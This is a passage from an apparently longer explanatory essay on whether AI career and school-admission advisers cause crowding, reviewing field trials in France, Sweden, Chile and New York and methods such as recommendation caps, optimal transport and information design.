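These mathematicians were reacting to recent AI results as well as to forecasts. An AI model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and an AI-generated solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem appeared in September, as the researchers were preparing the survey. Some respondents worried less about finding a job than about what the job would be like. One didn't enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave. People who leave for that reason are responding to a change in the work that has already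 begun.

Others feared that institutions would act on a forecast. One worried that universities would use AI to justify hiring fewer permanent faculty and spending less on research. Another imagined an administrator choosing between paying for $2,000 of AI use for a professor and funding a postdoctoral grant of $40,000 a year, while AI companies insisted that the cheaper option was just as good. If administrators cut posts because they believe the companies, the forecast of fewer posts comes true even if AI can't replace the people who would have held them.

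The survey records these fears but doesn't measure whether universities have cut any posts. One respondent thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would grow, because more of them would be needed to keep up with what AI produces. If universities keep the same number of posts and many young mathematicians leave, those who stay will face less competition for each post. A forecast that jobs will be hard to get would then defeat itself, provided that hiring committees and funders didn't also believe it.

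## Does advice lose value when many people get it?

A randomized trial can separate the effect of advice from other changes happening at the same time, which surveys and enrollment figures can't do, because researchers choose at random who gets the advice and compare them with the rest. But the comparison is reliable only if advising one person doesn't affect anyone else. When people compete for the same jobs or places, those who get advice may gain at the expense of those who don't, so a trial can show a large benefit even when the advice produces no overall gain.

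Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for work and employers have 500 jobs to fill. Anyone who gets advice on where to apply becomes 1.25 times as likely to find a job as someone who doesn't, but employers hire 500 people whatever happens:

| People who get advice | Chance of a job with advice | Chance without advice | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 61.0% | 48.8% | 500 |
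| 50% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 500 |
| Everyone | 50% | – | 500 |

If a tenth of job seekers get the advice, an ordinary trial measures a benefit of about 12 percentage points in their chance of getting a job. If half get it, the trial measures nearly the same benefit, 11 points, but half of that difference now exists because the advice has lowered the chances of people who didn't get it. Once everyone gets it, their chances are the same as they were before anyone did.

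A second town might have another 50 jobs that nobody has noticed. Advice that leads people to those jobs could raise the number hired to 550. An ordinary trial could show the same benefit in both towns, even though the advice increases employment in only the second.

### Varying the share of people who get advice

Researchers can tell the two towns apart with a *saturation trial*. They divide a country into separate markets, such as areas where most people both live and work. They randomly choose what share of people to advise in each market, for example none, a quarter, half or everyone, and then randomly choose the individuals. As the share rises, people without advice do worse and total hiring stays the same in markets like the first town, while total hiring rises in markets like the second.

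The markets have to be fairly separate. If people from an advised town take jobs in a town without advice, the town without advice looks worse than it should, and the advice looks more effective than it is. The trial also needs many markets, because a trial with 800,000 people in ten towns gives only ten measurements of total hiring, one per town. A simpler version gives no advice in some markets and advises a fixed share of people in the others.

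Economists had reason to worry about such effects before AI advisers existed. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) cites, among other evidence, a 2013 trial by Crépon and colleagues to show that harm to other job seekers can offset part of the benefit of employment programs. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altmann and colleagues gave online job-search advice at scale and found that gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received it.

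### Job recommendations in France

In November and December 2019, the French public employment service emailed about 530,000 job seekers links to particular employers, while another 270,000 got no email. Behaghel and colleagues chose the employers from about 40,000 establishments that the service's website, La Bonne Boîte, predicted would hire soon, whether or not they had advertised a job.

About 19 percent of job seekers found work over the next four months, and the emails made no clear difference to that share. The share who found a short-term job rose by 0.14 percentage points from about 15 percent, a relative increase of 1 percent. If the emails had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 9 times in 100.

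The effect was small mainly because few people acted on the emails. Job seekers applied to 7.3 percent of the employers recommended to them, but the researchers estimate that they would have applied to 6.2 percent anyway. A hundred recommendations therefore led to about one additional application. About one in 143 of those applications led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied across all the employers on the website.

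Behaghel and colleagues tested for crowding by recommending some employers to about 41 job seekers each and others to about 85. Applicants succeeded 0.77 percent of the time at the first group of employers and 0.66 percent at the second, a difference that was again only marginally significant. The lower rate is consistent with crowding, but chance probably exaggerated the difference. The additional recommendations increased applications by only about 4 percent, so even if employers hired nobody extra, the success rate should have fallen by about 4 percent, not 13.

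The researchers also tried using the 310 of France's 404 local labor markets they had left out of the experiment for comparison. The emails' direct effect was too small to tell whether other job seekers had lost out. So the trial gives some evidence of crowding at individual employers but can't show whether the emails increased employment overall.

### Vacancy suggestions in Sweden

A Swedish trial was more successful at changing where people applied. Platsbanken, the public employment service's website, lists almost all the country's advertised vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023, *How can AI improve search and matching?*) built a system that suggested vacancies viewed by people with similar browsing histories. The trial ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies.

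The researchers randomly chose half the users to see suggestions and half the vacancies to be eligible for them. To measure crowding, they also had the system pick vacancies for the other users without showing them the picks. These users had no reason to treat eligible and ineligible vacancies differently. If they got fewer jobs at the vacancies suggested to others, competition from those people was the likely cause.

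Users who saw suggestions sent 31 percent more applications to the suggested vacancies but no more in total, because they sent fewer to other vacancies. Among users registered with the employment service, suggestions raised the share who had any work over the following months by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5 percent, a relative increase of about 0.7 percent.

Suggesting a vacancy made a person 10 percent more likely to work for that employer. This overstates the gain in employment, because the figure also rises when someone takes a suggested job instead of another one. Across all the vacancies the system picked for a user, including those the website withheld, the gain was 2 percent. An undated and apparently later summary, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?* by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, gives 5 percent instead of 10 and puts the overall rise in employment at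 0.6 percent.

Crowding reduced the 2 percent gain by only about 0.05 points. Users who saw no suggestions were 1.5 percent less likely to get a job at the vacancies the website was suggesting to others than at those it withheld. The suggested vacancies had received only about 2 percent more applications. If each employer hires a fixed number of people, that increase should lower each applicant's chance by about 2 percent, which is close to the 1.5 percent observed. The suggestions probably caused little crowding because they added few applications to any one vacancy, not because employers responded by hiring more people.

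Other results fit this explanation. Employers with more vacancies in the scheme didn't hire noticeably more people, although Le Barbanchon and colleagues caution that a 2 percent rise in applications may be too small to show up in hiring. They also ran a simple saturation trial during the last five months of the experiment, keeping half of the local markets outside Stockholm free of suggested vacancies. In the markets where the system operated, vacancies it couldn't suggest got slightly fewer clicks and applications than vacancies in the markets without suggestions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Employers' staff numbers didn't clearly differ either. The advice helped the people who received it, but some of their gain may have come from other applicants.

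### School and college places in Chile

Admissions provide a clearer test because the number of places is known and a central system decides who gets them. In Chile's system for selective universities, applicants rank up to ten programs, and each program ranks applicants by their grades and test scores. In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) found that close to 40 percent of applicants didn't list their favorite program, and about 28 percent left out programs they would have preferred to no place at all. Applicants who were pessimistic about their chances of admission tended to omit their favorites, while optimistic applicants tended to omit safer choices.

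The researchers gave applicants personal web pages while there was still time to change their lists. Some pages included the applicant's chance of admission to each program and the risk of ending up with nothing. Applicants who saw this information were 10 percent more likely to change their list. Among those whose original list would have left them without a place, the chance of getting a place rose by 44 percent. Those who were already set to get a place became 20 percent more likely to get into a program they had ranked higher.

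A gain for one applicant could still mean a loss for another. Larroucau and colleagues used the applications from the trial and the rules of the admission system to simulate what would happen if everyone got the information. They found that crowding would not cancel the benefit, because students had different preferences and many programs had free places, which applicants could take without displacing anyone.

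Chile's education ministry introduced the information nationwide in 2023. To evaluate it, the researchers sent applicants WhatsApp messages encouraging them to look at it. They estimate that the information roughly doubled the chance of a place for applicants who would otherwise have had none, so the advice remained valuable to its users even when everyone could get it. But this evaluation also compares people competing for the same places, so the free places and the simulation are better evidence that users didn't simply displace others.

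Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025), in *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions*, tested this more directly in Chile's school assignment system. They grouped 379,460 applicants into local markets by home location and nearby schools. Families in randomly chosen markets received a personalized email and WhatsApp message listing schools within two kilometers and the child's chance of admission to each. Families in the other markets received only a general report. In a separate small trial, the researchers kept advised families at least half a kilometer apart so that few close neighbors would react to the same advice.

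Families who got personalized advice added schools and reordered their lists, and in the markets where everyone was advised, fewer children ended up without a place. Allende and colleagues found no harmful crowding and no harm to families without advice. This strongly supports giving advice widely, because neighbors would have received similar lists of schools, which could have caused crowding. The small trial somewhat overestimated how much the advice reduced the risk of having no place, so the advice may have lost a little value when neighbors got it too. The study is still in progress, and its published summary does not give the sizes of these effects.

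Yet Chiang and colleagues cite another 2026 paper by Neilson as documenting crowding caused by information and recommendation tools in the same school system. They don't say how large the effect was or which tools caused it, and it is unclear why the findings differ. Both findings may be true. Suppose advice helps 50 children who would otherwise have had no place get into schools with room, but also persuades 200 more families to apply to a popular school that is already full. Fewer children would be without a place, but more would compete for the popular school. The tools in the two studies may also have recommended schools differently.

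Neilson coauthored both the college and the school trials and founded ConsiliumBots, a company that has contracts with Chile's education ministry. This is a reason to want independent replication, though random assignment and official admission records leave less room for bias than a company's survey of its own users would.

### Crowding predicted from smaller trials

Bobba and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in Mexico City. In a trial, they gave prospective high school students feedback on their academic performance to help them choose school tracks that matched their skills. They then used the trial results in a model to predict what would happen if all students received the feedback. According to Larroucau and colleagues, they found that a shortage of places at popular schools would offset part of the benefit. Chiang and colleagues report that the resulting crowding could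 also harm equity.

Larroucau and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2019 study by Allende, Gallego and Neilson, in which parents learned about the quality of schools. When the researchers used a model to extend their small trial to a whole city, the limited number of school places greatly reduced the predicted gain.

These findings don't contradict the Chilean trial of whole markets, because they concern different advice and different shortages. They are weaker evidence of what happens at scale, since nobody observed the crowding. A model depends on assumptions about how people would react and whether schools would add places. The model could overstate the harm if popular schools expanded, or understate it if families reacted more strongly than they did in the trial.

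### When there is room for more people

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much room people had to move somewhere better without displacing others. The simplest case is when some places are unfilled, but a labor market can also have room if some employers struggle to fill jobs while others have many applicants.

The French trial suggests that job seekers often don't know which employers have room to hire more people. At employers with above-median predicted hiring, 0.95 percent of applications succeeded, compared with 0.28 percent at the others. Without recommendations, however, job seekers applied to the two groups at nearly the same rates. An adviser that can identify which employers are hiring could create jobs by telling job seekers about them, if those employers have work that would otherwise go undone.

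Advice can also be useless because people have too few options, even when there is no crowding. Neilson's lecture *AI Supported Digital School Choice* (2026) compared similar advice in two cities. In Tacna, Peru, families added up to 23 percent more schools to their lists, and their risk of having no place fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. In Manta, Ecuador, the advice had little or no effect, which Neilson attributes to fewer nearby schools and weaker outreach on WhatsApp. A small gain from widespread advice therefore doesn't prove that too many people followed it.

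### When people get different advice

Personal warnings about admission tend to change people's applications in different ways. An overconfident applicant learns to add a safer program, while a pessimistic one learns to apply to a favorite. Larroucau and colleagues contrast this with information about school quality, which encourages most families to want the same schools. This difference may explain why the 2019 model predicted serious crowding while the college trial found little.

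An AI adviser can spread people across different choices or steer them toward the same ones, depending on what it tells them. People warned that they are likely to miss every program on their list will turn to different alternatives, depending on their scores and preferences. But a forecast that nurses will earn more than teachers gives nearly everyone who asks the same ranking of the two occupations. Pay forecasts are therefore more like information about school quality, and the good results from personal admission warnings may not carry over to them. Telling each person how well an occupation suits them would spread people out more, but only if their skills and interests differ.

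### When people act on the advice

The number of people who receive advice is a poor measure of how much crowding it could cause. In the French trial, two-thirds of the job seekers in the chosen markets were assigned to get emails, but an employer recommended to 85 people got, on average, less than one application beyond the roughly 10 it would have received anyway.

If people trusted an adviser enough for each recommendation to raise their chance of applying by 20 percentage points instead of one, the recommendations would bring the same employer 17 additional applications, giving it about 27 applicants instead of 11. We can't tell from the French trial what would happen to those applicants, even though it included 800,000 people. An AI adviser with a smaller audience could have this much influence if a larger share of its users followed its advice.

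People's responses to advice can also vary a lot. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which job seekers received suggestions of occupations. Among people with favorable or accurate beliefs, the suggestions raised applications to the suggested occupations by 21 percent. Pessimistic job seekers mostly ignored the suggestions, although taking part still improved their prospects of finding work. The effects were concentrated among people who already saw opportunities outside the occupation they were aiming for.

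An adviser may therefore have the most influence on choices between occupations that its users were already considering. If thousands of people are undecided between accounting and data science, a small push could move many of them at once. The same push might have no visible effect on people who had never thought of either job. The average share of users who follow the advice would not show this difference.

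### When the tool spreads people out

The French and Swedish researchers designed their recommendations to limit crowding. The French team used a model in which each additional applicant is less useful to an employer, so it avoided sending too many people to the same one. The Swedish system excluded vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the previous 30 days, about 15 percent of the most popular ones. It also helped people more when it suggested less popular vacancies. In New York, Chiang and colleagues went further and capped the number of students their tool sent to each school program.

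These trials therefore provide little evidence about a chatbot without such limits. Even with the same number of users and the same share of them following its advice, it could cause much more crowding than the Swedish system did.

Spreading people out also has a drawback if it sends them to jobs they are less suited to. In France, 0.75 percent of applications succeeded when the recommendation was for the job seeker's own occupation, compared with 0.50 percent when it was for a neighboring one. The difference could have arisen by chance, and the two groups weren't fully comparable, because the model mostly recommended new occupations to people whose own had few openings. In Sweden, suggestions further from a person's usual occupation or location tended to have larger effects. Whether a broader search helps probably depends on how much better the opportunities are and how easily people can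 do the new job.

### From months to careers

These outcomes come soon after the advice. Applicants hear about their school or college place in the same admissions season, the French study followed job seekers for four months, and the Swedish study measured employment within six months of people first receiving suggestions. The Chilean college trial had the longest follow-up, and its information made students 34 percent more likely to be enrolled in the same program two years later. No saturation trial appears to have followed people from choosing an occupation to the wages they earned.

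Larroucau and colleagues predict that the changes in college places will raise students' long-run earnings, but they have not observed those earnings. If the predictions are based on what earlier graduates earned, they could be too high once an adviser has sent many more students to the same programs.

Crowding would also be harder to detect in wages than in admissions. A college rejects particular applicants when a course is full, but if too many people train for an occupation, pay may fall slightly for everyone in it, including those who never used the adviser. A trial comparing the pay of entrants who used the adviser with that of entrants who didn't would find no difference, because the fall affects both groups equally.

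A saturation trial could detect the fall in the advice's value by comparing regions where different shares of students got it. But graduates move to other regions for work, which would lower wages there too. This would shrink the differences between regions, so the trial would underestimate the effect of crowding.

The delay could make crowding worse or milder than in the existing trials. As in the cobweb model, more classes may start training before the first results appear. But employers would also have years to create jobs for the extra graduates, whereas the French and Swedish researchers measured employment only a few months after people first got the advice.

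## How can an adviser avoid crowding people together?

An adviser can prevent crowding by limiting how many people it sends to each place. New York City has tried this in high school admissions, where more than 70,000 students a year rank their choices from about 900 programs and a central algorithm decides who gets in where. Since the 2024–25 admissions cycle, the application website has also shown students their chance of getting into many of these programs. It labels the chance "high" if it is at least 99 percent, "low" if it is less than 1 percent, and "medium" otherwise.

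Chiang and colleagues worked with the city's school system to recommend strong programs to students whose middle schools rarely sent anyone to them. They wanted to recommend a program only to students with a high chance of admission. But the recommendations could make those forecasts wrong by attracting extra applicants, which the website's figures didn't account for.

### Recommending every suitable program

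The researchers first simulated admissions without a limit, using the lists students submitted in 2024–25. They counted a program as suitable if it was at a high-performing school, the student had a high chance of admission and the school was within 45 minutes of home. About 11,400 students had at least one suitable program among the 56 considered. For a chosen share of these students, the researchers put one recommended program at the top of the list and reran the admissions algorithm.

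The website had told every follower that their chance of getting the place was at least 99 percent. With a follower share of 20 percent, only 70 percent of followers got it, and with a share of 50 percent, only 45 percent did. Most of the 56 programs admitted at least 80 percent of their high-chance applicants, but 7 did not at the lower share and 15 did not at the higher share.

Followers with few suitable programs were the least likely to get the place recommended to them. At the lower follower share, 91 percent of those with five or more suitable programs got it, compared with 52 percent of those with only one. Students who live far from most strong schools tend to be within reach of the same one or two. Bronx Latin was the only suitable program in the Bronx, and the only one at all for 1,304 students.

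Even so, personal recommendations did much better than a common list. Earlier projects in New York had given everyone at a middle school the same list of good schools nearby. When Chiang and colleagues simulated this with 20 percent of applicants following the list, 41 of the 56 programs rejected more than half of the followers who applied.

### Capping the recommendations

To prevent crowding, the researchers calculate a cap for each program, the largest number of students who can safely receive a recommendation for it. They start with caps high enough for each program to be recommended to every suitable student. They simulate which students follow the recommendations, rerun the admissions algorithm and check whether each program still admits at least 80 percent of its high-chance applicants. If any program fails, they lower its cap and repeat the simulation until every program passes. This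 takes about a day of computing for 56 programs.

When the next year's students apply, the researchers divide the recommendations among them within these caps. They give as many students as possible one recommendation before giving anyone a second. A student can take only one place, so a second recommendation usually adds less than another student's first.

| Method | Follower share | Students who get a recommendation | Followers who get the place | Students placed in a recommended program |
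|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 20% | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps | 20% | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| No caps | 50% | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
| Caps | 50% | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

At the higher follower share, almost as many students are placed with the caps as with unlimited recommendations, and the number of disappointed followers falls from about 3,100 to about 600. However, with the caps, more than 5,000 students with a suitable program get no recommendation.

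### A trial too small to cause crowding

In fall 2025, Chiang and colleagues tested the method on real applicants. They randomly chose whether all, half or none of the eligible students at each middle school would get recommendations, and emailed the parents of 444 students. For another 822 students who got no email, they identified the programs they would have recommended. To be cautious, they included only 15 programs and set the caps to keep acceptance at 95 percent even if 40 percent of students followed the recommendations.

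Of the students whose parents got an email, 16.4 percent ranked a recommended program, compared with 10.5 percent of the control group. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 100 trials. The share who got into a recommended program was 5.6 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the control group, but this difference is less certain (p = 0.071). No recommended program rejected a student who had received the recommendation.

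That last result is weaker than it sounds. Only 25 students depended on a decision by a recommended program, because most who listed one got into a program they had ranked higher. With no rejections among 25 students, the true rejection rate could still plausibly be as high as 11 percent. In the control group, where no recommendations could cause crowding, 27 of 28 such students got in.

The trial also hardly tested the caps. The emails led about 26 more students to list a recommended program, fewer than two per program across the 15 programs. Treated students had 1.65 suitable programs on average and got recommendations for 1.60 of them, so a tool without caps would have sent almost the same emails. The trial shows that the emails can change applications and that a large school system can run such a scheme. The evidence that caps prevent crowding at scale comes from the simulations.

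Those simulations depend on a good estimate of the follower share. In middle schools where half the eligible students were emailed suggestions, the other half were about 8 percentage points more likely to rank such programs than students in schools where no one was emailed. The researchers caution that this may be noise, but if parents or classmates passed the suggestions on, counting only the emailed students would understate how many people the emails influenced.

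The caps also depend on next year resembling last year. When the researchers recalculated them with the 2025–26 applications, the caps for 4 of the 15 programs fell to zero, because those programs could no longer admit 95 percent of high-chance applicants even without further recommendations. This change took only one year, but a career adviser would have to set caps several years ahead. The New York team also knew how many places each program had and how it ranked applicants. Nobody knows how many engineers employers will want in four years, so the method suits college places much better than occupations.

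Even good caps don't increase the number of places. If every student followed a recommendation, the 15 programs could take 873 of the 4,982 suitable students while still admitting 95 percent of high-chance applicants. To help more students without turning others away, the city would need more places at good schools.

### Matching everyone at once

Many recommendation tools still treat each user separately. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments with the French public employment service. Their best method ranked vacancies by combining how much a person would like the job with how likely the employer was to hire them. It led to more clicks and applications than the service's existing methods. But they deliberately excluded crowding from their model, in which a person's chance of being hired stays the same however many others see the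 same vacancy.

*Optimal transport* is a possible remedy. The name comes from the problem of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. In job recommendation, each job seeker has a fixed amount of attention to give, each job has a fixed amount to receive, and poor fit between person and job takes the place of transport cost. The solution spreads attention over all the jobs while keeping the overall fit as good as possible.

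*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with four job seekers and four jobs. Everyone's two best matches are jobs A and B, so if people apply only to their top two, A and B get four applications each and C and D get none. ReCon trains a recommendation model to reduce both its usual errors and the transport cost. The developer chooses how much weight to give each, and giving the transport cost more weight spreads people out more.

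The researchers tested ReCon on past applications from the public employment service of Flanders and the website CareerBuilder. With well-chosen weights, it spread recommendations more evenly than the original model and was about as good at predicting where people had applied. No job seeker received the recommendations, so the test doesn't show whether people would have followed them or found work. ReCon gives every job the same total attention, whether the employer wants one person or fifty. An adviser could instead recommend courses in proportion to the number of places on each, but doing the same for occupations would again require a forecast of future jobs.

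### Telling people about the competition

An adviser could also show people how crowded each option is and let them decide. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* describes several large experiments on an online job platform. When the platform showed which vacancies had few or no applicants, applications to those vacancies rose by 0.9 to 6.4 percent. People didn't cut their applications to busier vacancies by as much, and the additional applications were similar in quality to the others. This probably helped employers who would otherwise have had few candidates, but the change was small.

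When an adviser shows students how many people are applying to a course, it may matter whether the adviser explains the number. Without an explanation, a student might take a high number as a sign that the course is good. A dating platform tested a similar approach by showing users how much demand there was for other people. According to *Managing Congestion in a Matching Market via Demand Information Disclosure*, this improved matching most when a message also explained that a person in high demand has limited capacity to respond.

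More information can also make crowding worse. *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets* (Escobar and Montes, 2025) models students who must spend time finding schools before they can apply. If students learn that places are scarce, they apply to more schools to protect themselves, which makes each school harder to get into and leads others to do the same. In this model, fully revealing the number of places is never the best policy. Telling each student which school they would like best works better, because they then search less. These results assume that every school has more applicants than places. Where some schools have room, as in Chile, applying to more schools can help students find a place.

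People may also need practice to use information about crowding well. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving it to everyone made results worse at first and improved them only after people had adjusted. The early results are more relevant to students choosing a first career, because they get little practice.

An adviser can also make the forecast depend on how many people enter. In the earlier wage example, it could say that graduates will earn about $92,000 if 12,000 people a year enter, $80,000 if 15,000 do and $72,000 if 17,000 do. These statements remain true however many people act on them, as long as demand doesn't change, and someone can later check whichever one applied. But each student still has to guess how many others will enter, and if they all guess 12,000, too many will enter. The adviser can make the guess easier by reporting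 how many students have already enrolled. The adviser also has to know how strongly wages respond to the number of entrants, which is hard to estimate for an occupation where that number has barely changed.

### Ranges, lotteries and slower updates

An adviser can cause crowding over a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose it expects accountants to earn $80,000 and statisticians $78,000, but its forecasts are often wrong by $5,000. Naming accounting as the best choice may move thousands of people because of an error. The adviser can instead present both careers as about equally promising, so that people can decide by their own interests, which are more varied. In the New York survey, the most common reason families gave for not adding a recommended program was that its subject didn't interest the student.

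Offering a range of choices won't help much if most users want the same thing or take the first item on the list. The adviser could randomize the order, and could also recommend different options to people for whom they are equally good. Suppose 200 people would be equally happy on either of two courses with 100 places each. An adviser that always breaks ties the same way sends all 200 to one course. One that tosses a coin for each person would typically send about six too many people to one of the courses, and one that keeps count of its recommendations could split them evenly.

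Traffic researchers have studied private recommendations of this kind. In an example from *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020), the adviser randomly chooses whether to send three-quarters or half of its users along one route. Each user sees only their own recommendation and can't tell which split the adviser chose, while other drivers choose their own routes. Users also have to trust each other to follow the recommendations, as *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) points out, because a route stays quiet only if the others keep off it.

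Randomizing advice does little harm when the options are nearly equal. Otherwise, two people with the same grades and interests get better or worse advice by chance, and they may not know it was randomized.

Slower updates address a different problem, the rush that follows a change of forecast. Moving the forecast only part of the way to the new estimate can dampen a cobweb cycle, as in the earlier wage example. The adviser could also give the new forecast to some users first. But if demand has fallen for good, slow updates leave some students training for jobs that no longer exist, and it is hard to justify to them why the adviser withheld a correction it believed was right. Partial corrections are easier to defend when the new estimate is uncertain.

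### Loyalty to one person or to everyone

Steering someone away from a popular job can also benefit that person. Suppose two equally qualified people can each apply for one of two jobs, and nobody else is applying. Job A is worth 10 to either of them, and job B is worth 8. If both apply for A, each has an even chance of getting it, which is worth 5 on average. If one applies for B instead, that person gets a job worth 8, so the adviser can recommend it in good faith.

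If B is worth only 3, the person who goes there gives up 2 on average. But the two people together get 13 instead of 10, because otherwise one of them gets nothing. An adviser would therefore send one of them to B if it served the pair, but not if it served each person separately.

This conflict matters more for places and vacancies than for flexible wages. When an extra worker pushes wages down, employers and their customers gain what the other workers lose. At the equilibrium of 15,000 entrants in the wage example, one more worker is worth as much to employers as that person could earn elsewhere, so the adviser only has to make an accurate forecast that people will act on. If it kept more people out to raise its users' pay, it would be acting like a cartel. But when two people compete for one job while another stays empty, no employer gains enough from the extra applicant to make up for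 the empty post.

A fully informed and selfish person would refuse to go to B for 3. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites a proof of a similar limit for large crowds of drivers. If the drivers are perfectly rational and already know the conditions, the only recommendations they will all follow are ones that don't change traffic. An adviser can do better if it knows something its users don't. For example, *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) shows that when road conditions are uncertain, carefully choosing what to reveal can reduce congestion.

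### When people would still follow the advice

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, worked out how far an adviser can use such knowledge to benefit later users at the expense of earlier ones. One of their examples is the navigation app Waze, whose cofounder admitted that it sometimes sends a driver along a route because it has no information about it. The driver may lose time, but later drivers learn whether the route is fast.

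In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options with fixed but unknown payoffs. Only the adviser sees what earlier people received. The first option pays between −1 and 5, with every value equally likely, for an average of 2. The second pays between −5 and 5, for an average of 0, so the first person takes the first option. If the adviser announced the result, the second person would try the other option only if the first had paid less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody would ever try the second option, even though it might pay 5.

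Now suppose the adviser keeps the result secret and recommends the second option whenever the first paid less than 1, which happens one time in three. Users who hear this recommendation can work out that the first option pays 0 on average in such cases, the same as the second, so they have no reason to refuse. But if the first option paid 0.8, they give up 0.8 on average for the benefit of later users. Across all such cases, users who follow the recommendation do no worse on average than if they had ignored the adviser, but worse than if it had told them the result.

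Later users have more reason to trust a recommendation of the second option, because the adviser may already know that it is better. This lets the adviser test the second option in more cases. Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of people who end up with the worse option stays below a fixed limit, however many people come. If people don't know their place in line, the conflict disappears, because each is as likely to benefit from a test as to be the one who carries it out. The policy with the best average result then also gives each person the best expected result.

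This is a reasonable argument for occasionally recommending a little-known occupation to find out how people do in it, but a much weaker one for spreading people out, because the payoffs in the model don't depend on how many people choose each option. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) extends the approach to people who affect one another's payoffs. However, an adviser can stop testing an occupation after a few people have tried it, whereas a popular course has too many applicants every year. Students whose grades are close to the cutoff can also guess that the adviser will send them elsewhere, so a policy that is good for the average student may not appeal to them.

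### Consent, disclosure and fairness

People in Kremer and colleagues' model know the adviser's policy and still follow its advice, so an adviser that spreads people out has little excuse for hiding that it does. It could tell users that its suggestions take other applicants into account, and also show them the unadjusted list. Some would choose the unadjusted list, which would bring back part of the crowding. But if most users did so once they understood the policy, the adviser could hardly claim that they had agreed to it.

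The caps in the New York scheme affected only which programs the emails highlighted, a sensible safeguard because any student could still look up their chance at other programs on the website and apply. A career adviser could similarly vary what it recommends while giving everyone who asks the same honest forecast. Lowering a student's stated chance to keep them away from a popular course would be lying to them for somebody else's benefit.

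Most families seem to want recommendations. In the researchers' survey, 173 of 195 families who hadn't received any said they would have liked them. However, only about one in nine invited families responded, and families who want recommendations might not agree to miss one because of a cap.

An adviser who limits recommendations also has to decide who gets them. When Chiang and colleagues simulated caps, 9 students from areas with no other suitable program got into Bronx Latin if recommendations were given out arbitrarily, and 25 did if students with fewer options had priority. Students elsewhere who could also reach Bronx Latin didn't lose out overall, because more of them got into other recommended programs.

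The caps protect applicants with a high chance of acceptance, but the newcomers still take places from other applicants. With a follower share of 20 percent, the average acceptance rate for applicants with a medium chance fell from 64 to 49 percent. About 76 percent of the students who lost places were eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches, compared with 86 percent of those who gained them, so the exchange slightly favored poorer students. In New York, public officials approved these priorities. A private company could choose different ones, for example by reserving the least crowded options for paying customers.

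### When rivals send people to the same places

A cap on recommendations works only if the adviser knows what other advisers and applicants are doing. Chiang and colleagues assumed that students who got no recommendation would apply as before. If a program has room for 100 more recommendations and three advisers each recommend it to 100 people, 300 people will hear that it is a safe choice.

Competing advisers also have less reason to prevent crowding than a single adviser would. When 200 people apply for 100 places, one more applicant takes about half a place from the others, on average. If an adviser sends that applicant and its existing users make up a fifth of the others, those users together lose only a tenth of a place, while the new applicant gains half a place. The adviser's users gain overall, even though the number of places hasn't changed.

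*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) studies this problem with competing navigation platforms. Each platform minimizes its own users' travel time and can recommend a slower route only if the driver would lose no more than a set amount by following it. In a small example road network, traffic could be faster overall when drivers tolerated larger losses. But even if drivers' tolerance was the same, the platforms could still do worse than a single adviser serving everyone.

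Competition for users adds to the pressure. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) describes a result in which two platforms compete for users who care only about their immediate benefit, and both end up recommending whatever currently looks best for each user. A platform that gives some people worse recommendations in order to learn may enter what *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls a "death spiral", where a poorer reputation leads to fewer users, less data and even worse recommendations. This work is about testing unknown options, but an adviser that sent people to less popular courses to benefit others could lose users in the same way. An adviser that steered people away from courses that would probably reject them might gain a good reputation.

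Self-interest can lead people to spread out if they know where their rivals are crowding. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models employers who all use the same algorithm to score applicants. Suppose an applicant has a 90 percent chance of passing an interview, but three firms interview them and would all reach the same verdict. Each firm then has only a 30 percent chance of hiring them, so it would do better to interview someone with a 50 percent chance whom no other firm interviews. Firms that take this into account choose different people. When there are many such firms and each can interview only a few applicants, total hiring comes close to what a central planner could achieve.

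A firm can't easily tell from its own records how many others are interviewing the same people. In a simple case with two groups of applicants, Baek and colleagues found that a firm could need hundreds of observations to learn which group was the better choice. They conclude that the shared hiring platform would have to show firms how much competition they face. A large career adviser sees many more outcomes than one firm does, but only years after it gives the advice.

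A public agency could fill part of this gap by collecting current numbers of applications, enrollments and places for each course. It could also ask advisers how many people they have sent to each one. With those figures, three advisers could share a limit of 100 recommendations for a course instead of each making 100. Companies may not want competitors to see their figures, but the agency could publish only the totals.

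Publishing the totals to everyone at once can also cause crowding. If every adviser sees that a course has few applicants and recommends it, the course may be full within days. Frequent updates during an application season would let advisers stop recommending the course in time. For an occupation that takes four years to enter, the agency would do better to assign each adviser a share of the expected places in advance, though the number of places would still be a guess.

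## How should an AI career adviser be tested?

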